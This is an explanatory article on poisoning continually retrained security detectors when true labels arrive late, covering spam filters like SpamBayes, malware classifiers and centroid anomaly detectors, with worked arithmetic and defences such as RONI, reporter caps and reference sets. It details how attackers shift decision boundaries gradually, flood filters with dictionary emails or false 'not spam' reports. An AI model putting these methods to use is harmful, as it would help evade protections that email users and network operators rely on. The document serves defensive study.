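# Data poisoning of continually updated detectors when labels arrive late

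## How detectors keep learning and why labels arrive late

In computer security, a detector is a program that sorts incoming items, such as emails, card payments, files or network connections, into harmful and harmless ones. Most current detectors contain a model, a set of parameters that a learning algorithm has fitted to past items (the training data). A classifier learns from past items that each carry a label, "harmful" or "harmless". An anomaly detector learns what ordinary items look like and raises an alarm when an item differs from them. Spam filters and malware detectors are mostly classifiers, while intrusion detectors more often look for anomalies, as Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues describe in *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020).

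A continually updated detector is a classifier or anomaly detector that its operator keeps training on recent data while it is in use. Some of that data comes from the people the detector is meant to stop. The true label of an item often arrives days or months after the item, a gap called the label delay. During this delay, the pipeline (the software and staff that collect items, label them and train the model) has either no label for the item or a provisional label, which is used until the true one arrives. Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by controlling some of its training items or their labels. Label delay helps the poisoner because nobody can check provisional labels against the true ones until those arrive.

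### Updating item by item and in batches

A detector that never changed would become less accurate because of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between an item's features (its measurable properties) and its true label. In many fields, drift comes from seasons or ageing equipment. In security, attackers also cause it on purpose, because the detector has caught their earlier attempts. Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next.

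In their own 2020 experiment, they ran a malware classifier, trained on the first year's apps, over nearly 350,000 Android apps in order of first appearance. A version that updated the classifier but kept its original features reached an F1 score of 65.86% (F1 combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that are right). A version that also rebuilt its feature extractor, the component that turns a raw app into numbers, whenever drift appeared reached 75.05%. Updating can therefore change much more than the classifier's parameters, and new data can corrupt any component that the operator refits on it.

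Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, describe two ways of updating. With item-by-item updating, the model adjusts a little after each new item. With periodic retraining, items collect in a buffer, and the operator trains a new model on them after a fixed time or when performance falls below a threshold.

Under item-by-item updating, a poisoner's item changes the model at once, and there is no natural point at which to review a week's items together. If the item's provisional label was wrong, the error stays in the parameters after the true label arrives, unless the pipeline has kept the item and trains on it again. Updating from a buffer is slower, but staff can inspect the buffer, correct labels and remove items, and the next training run can use the corrected set. More generally, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) argued in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a learner that changes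 over time gives an adversary the chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

### Label delay, retraining interval and time to notice

Three lengths of time are easy to run together here, and they have different causes.

Label delay, which researchers on data streams also call verification latency, depends mostly on the world outside the model. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda et al., 2021) defines it as V = T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is the time at which an item becomes available and T(y) is the time at which its label does. The delay can be constant, random or infinite, meaning that the label never arrives (*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, 2025). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026)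 gives lending and medical screening as cases of infinite delay in which the model's own decision suppresses the label. A lender that rejects an applicant, for example, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The paper's example of a finite delay is a fraudulent card payment that a bank confirms only after weeks.

The operator sets the retraining interval, which is the time between training runs. Retraining every night instead of every month means the model learns sooner from whatever labels exist, including provisional ones, but it does not make the true labels arrive sooner.

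The time to notice runs from the start of an attack until someone realises it is under way. It can be shorter than the label delay, for instance when customers complain the same afternoon that their mail has vanished. It can also be much longer, because a true label establishes only that one item was harmful, not that several hundred items came from one sender who wanted to move the model. In some attacks every label is correct, so nobody can detect the attack from the labels.

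Operators usually hope to notice trouble by tracking the detector's errors, but they need labels to count errors. Prati and de Faria point out that evaluating only the labeled items can give biased results when labels come late or only for some items. They count each pending item by the model's own probabilities, so an item with a predicted 30% chance of being harmful counts as 0.3 of a harmful item until its label arrives. In their tests on synthetic streams and four real datasets, this correction recovered recall (the share of harmful items that the detector catches) in some of the real settings. It only partly repaired precision (the share of alarms that are right).

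The error in this interim estimate depends on the model's calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. A successful poisoning attack therefore makes the estimate unreliable, because it distorts the probabilities for the attack items. If the model gives each of 1,000 pending attack items a 2% chance of being harmful, the estimate counts 20 harmful items when all 1,000 are harmful.

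### Ways to treat an item without a label

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) assumed that the learner can get true labels for its training data, such as by sorting items by hand or watching what they do on a test system. When labels arrive late, this assumption holds only for older items. The pipeline has to leave recent items out, presume they are harmless, rely on the model's own predictions or pay someone to inspect them.

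The simplest option is to leave an item out of training until its label arrives. Gomes and colleagues observe that the amount of labelled data then limits how well the model can predict. The labelled data are also old, and Ceschin and colleagues found in 2020 that this can quickly harm performance. They withheld the labels of their Android apps for a set number of days and compared two classifiers, one with a drift detector (a monitor that triggers relearning when errors change) and one without. The drift detector helped a great deal when there was no delay. After a single day of delay, the classifier without it did better overall, and the other classifier's precision fell to half. They attribute this to the concept being relearned, which was already out of date when the drift detector signalled the drift.

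The model might be able to learn something from the waiting items before their labels arrive. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studied this problem for image classifiers, with labels that arrive a fixed number of steps late, and reported that existing methods had difficulty using the newer unlabelled images.

A pipeline that waits for final labels gives attackers time, because the model is not trained on examples of a new attack method until the waiting period ends and the next retraining is complete. An attacker who changes methods faster than that never faces a model trained on the current one. Waiting keeps false provisional labels out of training, but it does not protect against poisoned examples that are correctly labeled.

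The pipeline can instead treat an item as harmless until someone shows otherwise. When harmful items are rare, this assumption is nearly always right, and the model gets fresh training data without anyone having to label it. But every mistake is a harmful item labeled harmless, which teaches the model to let such items through.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes regular poisoning, in which the attacker controls the labels of the planted items, from clean-label poisoning, in which someone else assigns them. A pipeline that presumes items are harmless until their labels arrive effectively moves the attacker from the second, weaker position to the first, because whatever gets past the detector is labelled "harmless" for the whole delay. The attacker does not have to tamper with any labelling system.

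A third possibility is to let the model label the item itself and then train on the result. Stream researchers call these provisional labels pseudo-labels. Ceschin and colleagues mention DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself this way with no human involvement and no true labels. This is useful where volumes are large, but the model also trains on its own errors. Ceschin and colleagues warn that training on predicted labels may expose a model to poisoning and reduce its detection rate over time.

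The attacker can move the boundary in small steps without sending anything that the current model would flag. They send items that lie just on the harmless side, the model labels them harmless and trains on them, and the boundary moves outwards a little. The next batch can then lie slightly further out. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled items, does not remove the problem. NIST lists attacks on it that change the prediction for chosen targets by poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled items.

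Paid analysts provide the best labels but the fewest, and Ceschin and colleagues call the analyst a bottleneck in the learning process. The usual way to reduce the number of labels needed is active learning, in which the pipeline requests labels only for selected items, typically those on which the model is least certain. Gomes and colleagues point out that a human expert may answer too slowly, and that the selected items may be outdated if the stream has drifted in the meantime. Labels from analysts therefore have a delay of their own. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) notes that the active learning literature most often assumes an instant answer and has given little attention to finite delays, which are common in practice.

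Analyst review catches some attacks. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent its uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring. But an attacker who can guess how cases are selected for review can send items that the model confidently classifies as harmless, which analysts will not see, or send more uncertain items than the analysts have time to review.

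Many operators buy labels in bulk from an outside party, such as an antivirus company, and trust its verdicts. But *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a way to make antivirus engines label benign Android apps as malicious. These false labels then enter the training data of other detectors.

### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno and colleagues proposed a three-axis classification of attacks on learning systems in 2006 and developed it more fully in 2010.

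Influence refers to what the attacker can alter. A causative attack, such as data poisoning, changes the training data. An exploratory attack looks for items that the trained model already misclassifies, without changing its training.

The type of violation depends on which error the attacker wants the detector to make. In an integrity attack that uses poisoning, the attacker tries to make the detector miss harmful items. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make it raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless and perhaps its owner switches it off.

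Barreno and colleagues treat an attack's specificity as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few particular items, to indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class. A spammer with one advertisement to deliver is near the targeted end, while one who has a hundred variants and is content if any of them gets through is near the indiscriminate end.

In one published example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends innocent mail made of nearly the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two look almost identical to a filter that only counts single words. The attack doesn't depend on label delay, because the earlier mail is innocent and its true label teaches the filter what the spammer wants whenever it arrives. The main constraint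 is the retraining interval, since the filter must retrain on the innocent messages before the campaign starts.

Their causative availability attack instead makes the filter block ordinary mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Here too the label is correct, since the padded messages are spam. A pipeline that presumes unlabelled mail harmless would delay this attack, as long as the filter did not flag the messages on arrival. That presumption helps integrity attacks in particular.

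Authors use these terms differently. Barreno and colleagues (2006) counted both kinds of error towards an availability attack. In most of the literature on detectors, a false positive is a false alarm, but Laishram and Phoha write about systems that recognise valid users, so their "false positive" is an intruder whom the system lets in. NIST adds privacy as a third type of violation. Under availability, it discusses a case that looks more like an integrity attack by the definitions above. In this case, operators of industrial plants retrain detectors on operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training can make a real attack pass undetected later.

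NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Researchers have been slower to study systems that learn continuously. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests poisoning on pipelines that automatically train and tune streaming classifiers, still describes the security of such pipelines as little studied.

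### Twenty items a day

A small calculation shows how the intervals combine. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 items a day. From day 1, an attacker adds 20 harmful items a day of a new type that the detector does not flag. True labels arrive after 30 days. The operator retrains the model every seven days on everything received so far, treating unlabelled items as harmless and correcting each label when the true one arrives.

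| Retraining on day | Attack items sent so far | Wrongly labelled harmless | Correctly labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 14 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 21 | 420 | 420 | 0 |
| 28 | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| 35 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 42 | 840 | 600 | 240 |
| 63 | 1,260 | 600 | 660 |

From day 30 the number of wrong labels stays at 600, because each day 20 new items enter with a false label and 20 old ones receive their true label. This maximum is the attacker's daily rate times the label delay, 20 × 30, so a delay of 15 days would halve it to 300. Retraining more often does not lower it. Retraining nightly would only bring the first 20 wrong labels into the model on day 1 instead of the first 140 on day 7.

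The 600 items can matter even though they are only 0.2% of the 300,000 that await a label at any time, because most of the others look nothing like the attack. Through the retraining of day 28, every example of the new attack in the training data is labeled harmless, and the correctly labeled examples do not outnumber the wrong ones until the retraining of day 63. Whether the wrong labels are enough to make the model keep missing the attack depends on the learning algorithm and on how closely the new attack resembles older ones the model has learned to detect. Overall accuracy would give little warning in any case, because a detector that misses all 20 items a day loses only 0.2 percentage points.

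Many operators train only on a recent window of data to keep up with drift. Let r be the number of items the attacker submits per day, t the days since the attack began, D the label delay in days and W the window length in days. The number of wrong labels at a retraining is then r × min(t, D, W). At 20 items a day, with a 30-day delay and a 45-day window, wrong labels level off at 600 and correct ones at 300, however long the attack lasts. Correct labels can outnumber wrong ones only if the window is more than twice as long as the delay. If the window is no longer than the delay, no true label ever reaches training, because each item drops out of the window before its label arrives.

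If the same pipeline waits for labels, it trains only on the items in the last column of the table. It learns no wrong labels, but in practice it is somewhat more than 30 days behind every new attack, because a label that arrives on day 31 isn't used until the model is retrained on day 35. By then the attacker has sent 700 items to a model that hasn't been trained on any of them.

### Gates and checkpoints

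Defenders can intervene before or after the model changes. An update gate is a check that an item or a new model must pass before it can change the detector in use. Laishram and Phoha place one between the buffer and the training run. Their filter clusters similar items and discards those whose labels differ from their neighbours', on the reasoning that label flipping creates such mismatches. The attack of 20 items a day creates none, because all its unlabelled items carry the same provisional label as the ordinary traffic around them. An anomaly gate is an update gate that keeps items out of training when they look unlike past data. It might stop the 20 items, but it would also stop the first examples of any legitimate change in the stream.

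Other gates test the new model instead of the items. One such gate uses a reference set, a curated set of examples with trusted labels on which the operator tests each new model before release. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested a set made up of known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them. A model that misclassified unusually many of the intrusions might be compromised. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" that a classifier must predict accurately before it goes into production. Such a test can catch poisoning that worsens the detector's performance on types of item it could already classify. It is less useful in the example above, because a set compiled before day 1 contains no items of the new type.

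Rollback means replacing the current model with a checkpoint, a saved copy from an earlier date, that the operator believes predates the poisoning. The later the operator notices the attack, the older that checkpoint must be. If the operator in the example discovers the attack on day 45, six retrainings have already used mislabelled items, and the last clean model is the one that was in service before day 7. An operator who kept only the five most recent copies has no clean copy. One who kept more can restore a model trained on none of the data from the last 45 days, including any drift unrelated to the attack. The operator must then retrain that model on a buffer in which 900 attack items are mixed with 450,000 others, and 600 of the attack items still have no true label. In a recovery test, the operator deliberately poisons a copy of the system and measures how quickly and completely this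 procedure restores it.

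## Spam filters trained on users' mail and reports

A spam filter gets its true labels mainly from the people who receive the mail. They can press "spam" on a message in the inbox or "not spam" on one in the spam folder. The label delay lasts until a recipient opens the message and presses one of these buttons, which for many messages never happens. Until then, the filter's own verdict often serves as a provisional label. An attacker can poison the filter with false reports or, even if every label is correct, with the text of the mail they send.

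### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) how to poison SpamBayes, an open-source filter that users had downloaded over 700,000 times. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write any text but has little control over the headers, and every attack email is correctly labelled "spam" in the training data.

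SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and records only whether a token occurs. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and s(w) and h(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

P(w) = H·s(w) / (H·s(w) + S·h(w)).

This is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate mail. A word found only in spam gets 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail gets 0. A second formula pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

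f(w) = (k·x + n(w)·P(w)) / (k + n(w)).

Here n(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the score of a word that appears in no training email, and k is the weight given to x. The defaults are x = 0.5 and k = 1.

If the training data contain 10 spam and 10 legitimate emails, and "budget" appears in two of the legitimate emails and no spam, the word's raw score is 0 and its final score is 0.5/3, or 0.17. If the attacker then sends one spam email containing the word, its raw score rises to 10 × 1 / (10 × 1 + 11 × 2) = 0.31, and its final score rises to (0.5 + 3 × 0.31)/4 = 0.36. The table repeats the calculation for a common word and for a surname that occurs once.

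| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after, if in the attack email | Score after, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 8 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| budget | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Hendricks | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

One training email barely changes a spam filter's scores for common words, but it greatly changes its scores for rarer words, which mark a message as part of someone's ordinary correspondence.

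SpamBayes classifies a message using up to 150 tokens whose scores f(w) are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a way of pooling independent significance tests, into a message score I = (1 + A − B)/2. A equals 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w)), where F is the chi-square distribution function with two degrees of freedom per token, and B is the same expression with f(w) replaced by 1 − f(w). A is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and B is close to 1 when they look legitimate. By default, messages scoring up to 0.15 count as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as unsure.

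A message with five words that all behave like "budget" scores 0.03 before the attack email and 0.25 after it, so one correctly labelled spam email moves the message from legitimate to unsure. Five such emails raise its score to 0.70. The same arithmetic applies to a real training set, but because the set is far larger, changing the score this much takes more emails.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

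Adding a word to an attack email does not change the spam scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues concluded that extra words can only help the attacker. The best attack without any knowledge of the victim's mail therefore includes every possible word, though an attacker who wants to block one known message needs only the words in it.

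The dictionary attack approximates the first case. The researchers tested one version with the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. They trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the internal mail of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the dictionary version because it included slang and common misspellings. In this availability attack, the spammer gains even if the victim keeps the filter on, because a victim who searches the spam folder for lost mail sees the advertisements there.

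The 1% is a share of messages, not of text. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. A limit on message length would block emails this long, but an attacker could spread the words over more, shorter emails.

Earlier experiments had suggested that poisoning a filter takes a very large number of emails. Graham-Cumming, in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried to dilute the scores of typical spam words by sending a filter spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. His filter trained on its own verdicts, so each of these emails entered the spam data immediately. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 out of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and judged poisoning real but "either impractical or defeatable". A dictionary email has a much larger effect because it raises the spam scores of tens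 of thousands of words that people use.

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular legitimate email. For example, a contractor sends the victim spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees, so that the filter blocks the competitors' bids. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the original training mail, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, 60% of the targets changed classification. Guessing only some of the words is enough because including a word in the attack email raises its spam score much more than omitting it lowers the score, as the table above shows. When the attacker knew half the words, 100 attack emails caused the filter to misclassify the target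 32% of the time.

Other filters share the weakness. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) reports that Mozilla Thunderbird's filter, SpamAssassin's learning component and Bogofilter all use the same algorithm, but that the damage depends on how each product uses the learned classifier in its final decision.

*Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) applied the focused attack to Bogofilter. The targets were emails from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their passwords. Each attack email alternated words from genuine Helios messages with words from typical spam. In some cases, fewer than 50 attack emails pushed a genuine election email over Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold, even when the filter had been trained on the full Enron collection. The experiment assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam. In auto-update mode, Bogofilter can do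 this without the victim because it trains on its own verdicts, and the poisoning could then be complete before the victim opens any email.

The attack may go unnoticed for a long time in this case, because a voter who never receives an invitation has nothing to report as misfiled, and Helios takes no action when somebody doesn't vote. Jonker and colleagues also point out that an attacker could open an account with a large provider, send the attack emails there and mark them as spam, which might affect everyone who shares the filter. They did not try this on Gmail because they feared blocking real election mail.

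### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before it is added to the training data. The operator trains one filter on 20 messages drawn at random from the training pool, and a second on the same 20 messages plus the email being tested. Because the sample is so small, one extra message can make a measurable difference. Both filters then classify 50 other messages from the pool, and the operator counts how many more errors the second one makes. The operator does this for five random draws, averages the differences and leaves the email out of training if the average harm is too large.

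The researchers tried RONI on 105 dictionary attack emails and 120 ordinary spam emails. Among 50 validation messages, training on any one of the attack emails reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. With a threshold between these values, RONI rejected every attack email and no ordinary spam. The researchers did not try RONI on legitimate emails, so this trial did not measure how often it would reject them.

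The Berkeley group later ran a larger trial that used samples of 100 messages and included legitimate mail. RONI again caught every dictionary attack email, but when there was no attack it rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After training on the remaining messages, the filter classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly, down from 97%, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long because the operator had to train several filters for each message.

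RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from normal mail. These emails cause the filter to misclassify one future message, but RONI's validation messages come from past mail, which may have little in common with that message. In the later trial, RONI removed 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

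Late labels cause a similar problem because RONI tests an email together with its label, which may be provisional. Suppose a new kind of spam gets past the filter and the pipeline provisionally labels it legitimate. RONI may admit it, because training on it with that label may cause no extra errors on the 50 validation messages if none of them resembles it. Once recipients have reported the spam and its label has been corrected, RONI may reject it. The Berkeley group warned of this kind of rejection, since a new type of spam can look more like past legitimate mail than like past spam, and learning it as spam then causes errors on the old messages.

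### Moving the thresholds

The other defence leaves the attack emails in the training data and adjusts the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If all scores rose by the same amount, the messages would keep their order, and higher thresholds would restore the old classification.

To find suitable thresholds, the operator splits the training set in half, trains the filter on one half and scores the other. For any candidate threshold t, let m(t) be the number of spam emails that score below t and a(t) the number of legitimate emails that score above it. The operator calculates

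g(t) = m(t) / (m(t) + a(t)).

The function g(t) is the share of errors that would be missed spam if t were the only boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and it grows as t rises. The operator sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05, so that little spam falls below it, and the upper threshold where g is 0.95, so that little legitimate mail lies above it. The researchers also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which leave a narrower band for unsure mail.

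In a preliminary trial, the filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam and labeled only a moderate amount unsure. But it also labeled almost all spam unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. This is probably because the attack raises some scores more than others. A word that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise, whereas the score of "budget" in the example more than doubled. Legitimate mail therefore scores in the same range as spam, and an upper threshold high enough to keep nearly all legitimate mail out of the spam class also keeps out nearly all spam. Users would have to sort the unsure mail by hand, which Nelson and colleagues consider almost as troublesome as outright errors.

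The method also depends on the labels in the half used to set the thresholds. If false "not spam" reports cause high-scoring spam in that half to be labeled legitimate, a(t) grows and g(t) falls at every high value of t. Both thresholds then move up, and more spam reaches the inbox.

### False reports from recipients

In the 2008 experiments, attack emails always entered training as spam. The Berkeley group later dropped this restriction and let attackers plant emails labeled "legitimate". Attackers who controlled less than 10% of the training data could then get almost 90% of the spam they wanted to deliver past the filter. An attacker can get an email labeled "legitimate" by sending mail that the filter lets through and nobody reports, or by pressing "not spam". Webmail providers are exposed to false reports because anyone can open an account and receive mail.

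In June 2010, Microsoft described a scheme of this kind in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010). The company alleged in a lawsuit that spammers had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the main defendant denied that the messages were spam, saying that many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes.

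Spammers also used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts, as Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found in *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Their detection method, which clusters accounts, flagged 1.1 million as possibly compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The false votes delayed the provider in blocking the addresses the spammers sent from.

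Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. The campaigns mentioned earlier, at least four between late November 2017 and early 2018, were attempted integrity attacks of this kind. He gives no figures for the number of false reports or their effect on the filter, so the campaigns are evidence of persistent attempts but not of success.

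False reports have the most influence when they arrive before honest ones. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 100,000 accounts at nine in the morning, and the attacker controls 500 of them. Within minutes, the attacker uses all 500 to report the message as "not spam". About 1,000 honest recipients will report it as "spam" over two days, but only 20 do so in the first hour. If the provider updates the filter at ten o'clock, the training data will include 500 "not spam" reports and 20 "spam" reports, although "spam" reports will eventually outnumber the others by about two to one.

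If the filter has already put the campaign in the spam folder, honest users may never report it as spam. Nelson and colleagues assume that a typical user rarely, if ever, looks in that folder, and a user who does look has no reason to report a message already marked as spam. The attacker may then be the only source of new labels for that mail.

### Caps, comparisons and reference sets

Bursztein recommends three defences against false reports, as practical advice without measured results.

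One defense is to cap each reporter's influence, so that a small group of users or internet addresses cannot supply a large part of the training data. The provider can limit the number of examples per user or give each further report from the same user less weight. This requires no true labels, so it works before any honest report has arrived. If an account's first report counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on, five accounts with 100 reports each have a combined weight of about 26 instead of 500. But 500 accounts with one report each still have a combined weight of 500.

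Caps therefore raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. They would not have stopped the scheme Microsoft alleged, with its millions of accounts. Bursztein observes that limits on each account's activity have helped create a black market in accounts. Caps also reduce the weight of honest users who report often, some of whom would be the first to contradict the attacker.

He also advises providers to compare each newly trained model with the previous one. In a dark launch, the new model classifies live mail without affecting delivery, and the provider looks at where the two models disagree. An A/B test uses the new model on a fraction of the traffic, and a backtest runs it on past mail. All three methods can measure how much has changed without labels. In the example above, the comparison could show at ten o'clock that thousands of copies of one campaign had moved from the spam folder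 to the inbox. It could not show whether the move was right, because honest recipients who rescue a wrongly blocked newsletter change the filter in the same way. But staff can use the comparison to choose which messages to read, and they can check a few copies long before the honest reports arrive.

A slow attack could evade a check that compares each weekly model with the last. If consecutive models differ on 0.5% of mail, a 1% limit never stops a release, but the changes could add up to 5% after ten weeks. Comparing the new model with the one from ten weeks earlier would reveal the total change, which would also include whatever the filter has legitimately learned about new mail.

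Of the three defences, only the reference set compares the model's verdicts with true labels. Bursztein recommends including curated attacks and normal content representative of the system. The set's labels are already final, so missing reports do not affect the test. A filter poisoned by a dictionary attack should fail, because the set's normal mail is full of ordinary words. A filter poisoned by a focused attack would pass unless the set happened to include mail like the target.

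The test set should also reveal false reports about a familiar kind of spam, such as advertisements for counterfeit drugs, provided the operator sets a pass mark for each kind, since errors on one kind hardly change overall accuracy. The operator can add recent mail to cover new campaigns. But if the labels come from user reports, the attacker's false labels enter both the test set and the training data, and the poisoned model passes because its predictions match them. Staff can label the additions instead, but the test set then lags behind new campaigns by however long the labeling takes.

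Attackers also use reports to get legitimate content blocked, such as a competitor's. Bursztein advises providers to check whether reports are authentic and to combine them with other signals before penalising anyone. Gmail's filter, for example, combines a reputation system with several classifiers. Combining signals helps most when false reports cannot influence the other signals. The votes that Ramachandran and colleagues studied let spammers keep using the same sending addresses, so a reputation score based on such votes would not be an independent check.

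### Judging the reporters

A provider could also give less weight to people whose reports have proved unreliable. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests that this can fail when many raters coordinate. In Community Notes, users of the social network X rate notes that other users attach to posts. The paper examined a filter that removes raters it judges unhelpful. The filter removed almost all bad raters until their share reached a critical level, then stopped removing them. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people it removed were honest, even while it still caught a good portion of the bad ones. Switching the filter off made little difference to the error rates.

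These raters judged notes, not email, so the critical level does not carry over to spam filters. But late honest reports could put a spam filter in a similar position for a few hours at a time. In the campaign that began at nine o'clock, the attacker controls 0.5% of the receiving accounts but 96% of those that have reported by ten. A provider that rated reporters at ten by their agreement with the majority would mark down the 20 honest ones. It could instead wait and rate them against labels that staff have confirmed, but new accounts would have no record to judge.

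## Anomaly detectors that learn from traffic they did not flag

Email users can report messages that the filter misclassified, but nobody reads the packets that cross a company's network gateway. A network intrusion detector may therefore get no true label for an item until an incident reveals that the item was part of an attack.

For this reason, many operators use anomaly detectors, which they train on benign traffic alone. *IDSForge* (2026) explains that these detectors can flag new kinds of attack. Operators can confirm that an alarm was false, but they have no comparable check on traffic that raised no alarm.

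The learned boundary becomes outdated as traffic changes, and the easiest data to retrain on is recent traffic that the current model did not flag. Every such item enters training with the provisional label "harmless", and nobody ever corrects most of these labels. For those items, the label delay D in the earlier formula for the number of wrong labels, r × min(t, D, W), is infinite, so only the length of the training window, W, limits how many wrong labels build up.

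### What an anomaly gate stops

Leaving flagged items out of training is a form of anomaly gate in which the detector filters its own training data. Suppose a detector looks only at the length of web requests and has learned that normal requests have up to 1,000 bytes. An attacker has a 1,500-byte exploit, an input that makes a faulty program run the attacker's code. If the attacker first sends hundreds of harmless 1,500-byte requests to raise that limit, the detector flags them all and does not train on them, so the gate blocks this abrupt poisoning.

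Training only on unflagged traffic does not stop gradual poisoning. The attacker moves the boundary in small steps, as with the detectors described earlier that train on their own predictions. For example, if a detector flags requests over 1,000 bytes and the attacker sends requests just under that limit, retraining might raise the limit to 1,010 bytes, and the attacker can then send slightly longer requests. At 10 bytes per retraining, the limit reaches 1,500 bytes after 50 retrainings.

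Frequent retraining helps this attacker, who can take each step only after the model has learned the previous one. Fifty retrainings take almost a year if the operator retrains weekly, but only seven weeks if nightly.

### How far one accepted point can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many items such an attack takes. Their detector represents each item as a point x in a space of many dimensions. Its model of normal traffic is a ball whose centre c is the mean of n training points and whose radius r is fixed. The detector raises an alarm if

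‖x − c‖ > r,

that is, if the point lies outside the ball. It discards points that raise an alarm and uses every other point to update the centre.

The update depends on the detector's memory. If the memory grows, the detector keeps all its points, and the k-th new point changes the centre to

c + (x − c)/(n + k).

If the memory has a fixed size, the detector must remove something whenever it adds a point. In the simplest version, it removes a copy of the current centre, which gives

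c + (x − c)/n.

An accepted point is at most r from the centre, so with a fixed memory it can move the centre by at most r/n. The attacker achieves this maximum by placing the point on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the exploit they want to use later. The ball moves with its centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out.

Let D be the total distance the centre has moved towards the exploit, measured in radii. With a fixed memory, each attack point adds 1/n, so after i points

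D = i/n.

With a growing memory, each point counts for less than the one before:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to the logarithm. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker therefore needs n × D points against a fixed memory and at least n × (e^D − 1) against a growing one. The table gives both numbers for n = 1,000.

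| Distance of the exploit outside the ball, in radii | Points needed, fixed memory | Points needed, growing memory (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.179 | 179 | 196 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |

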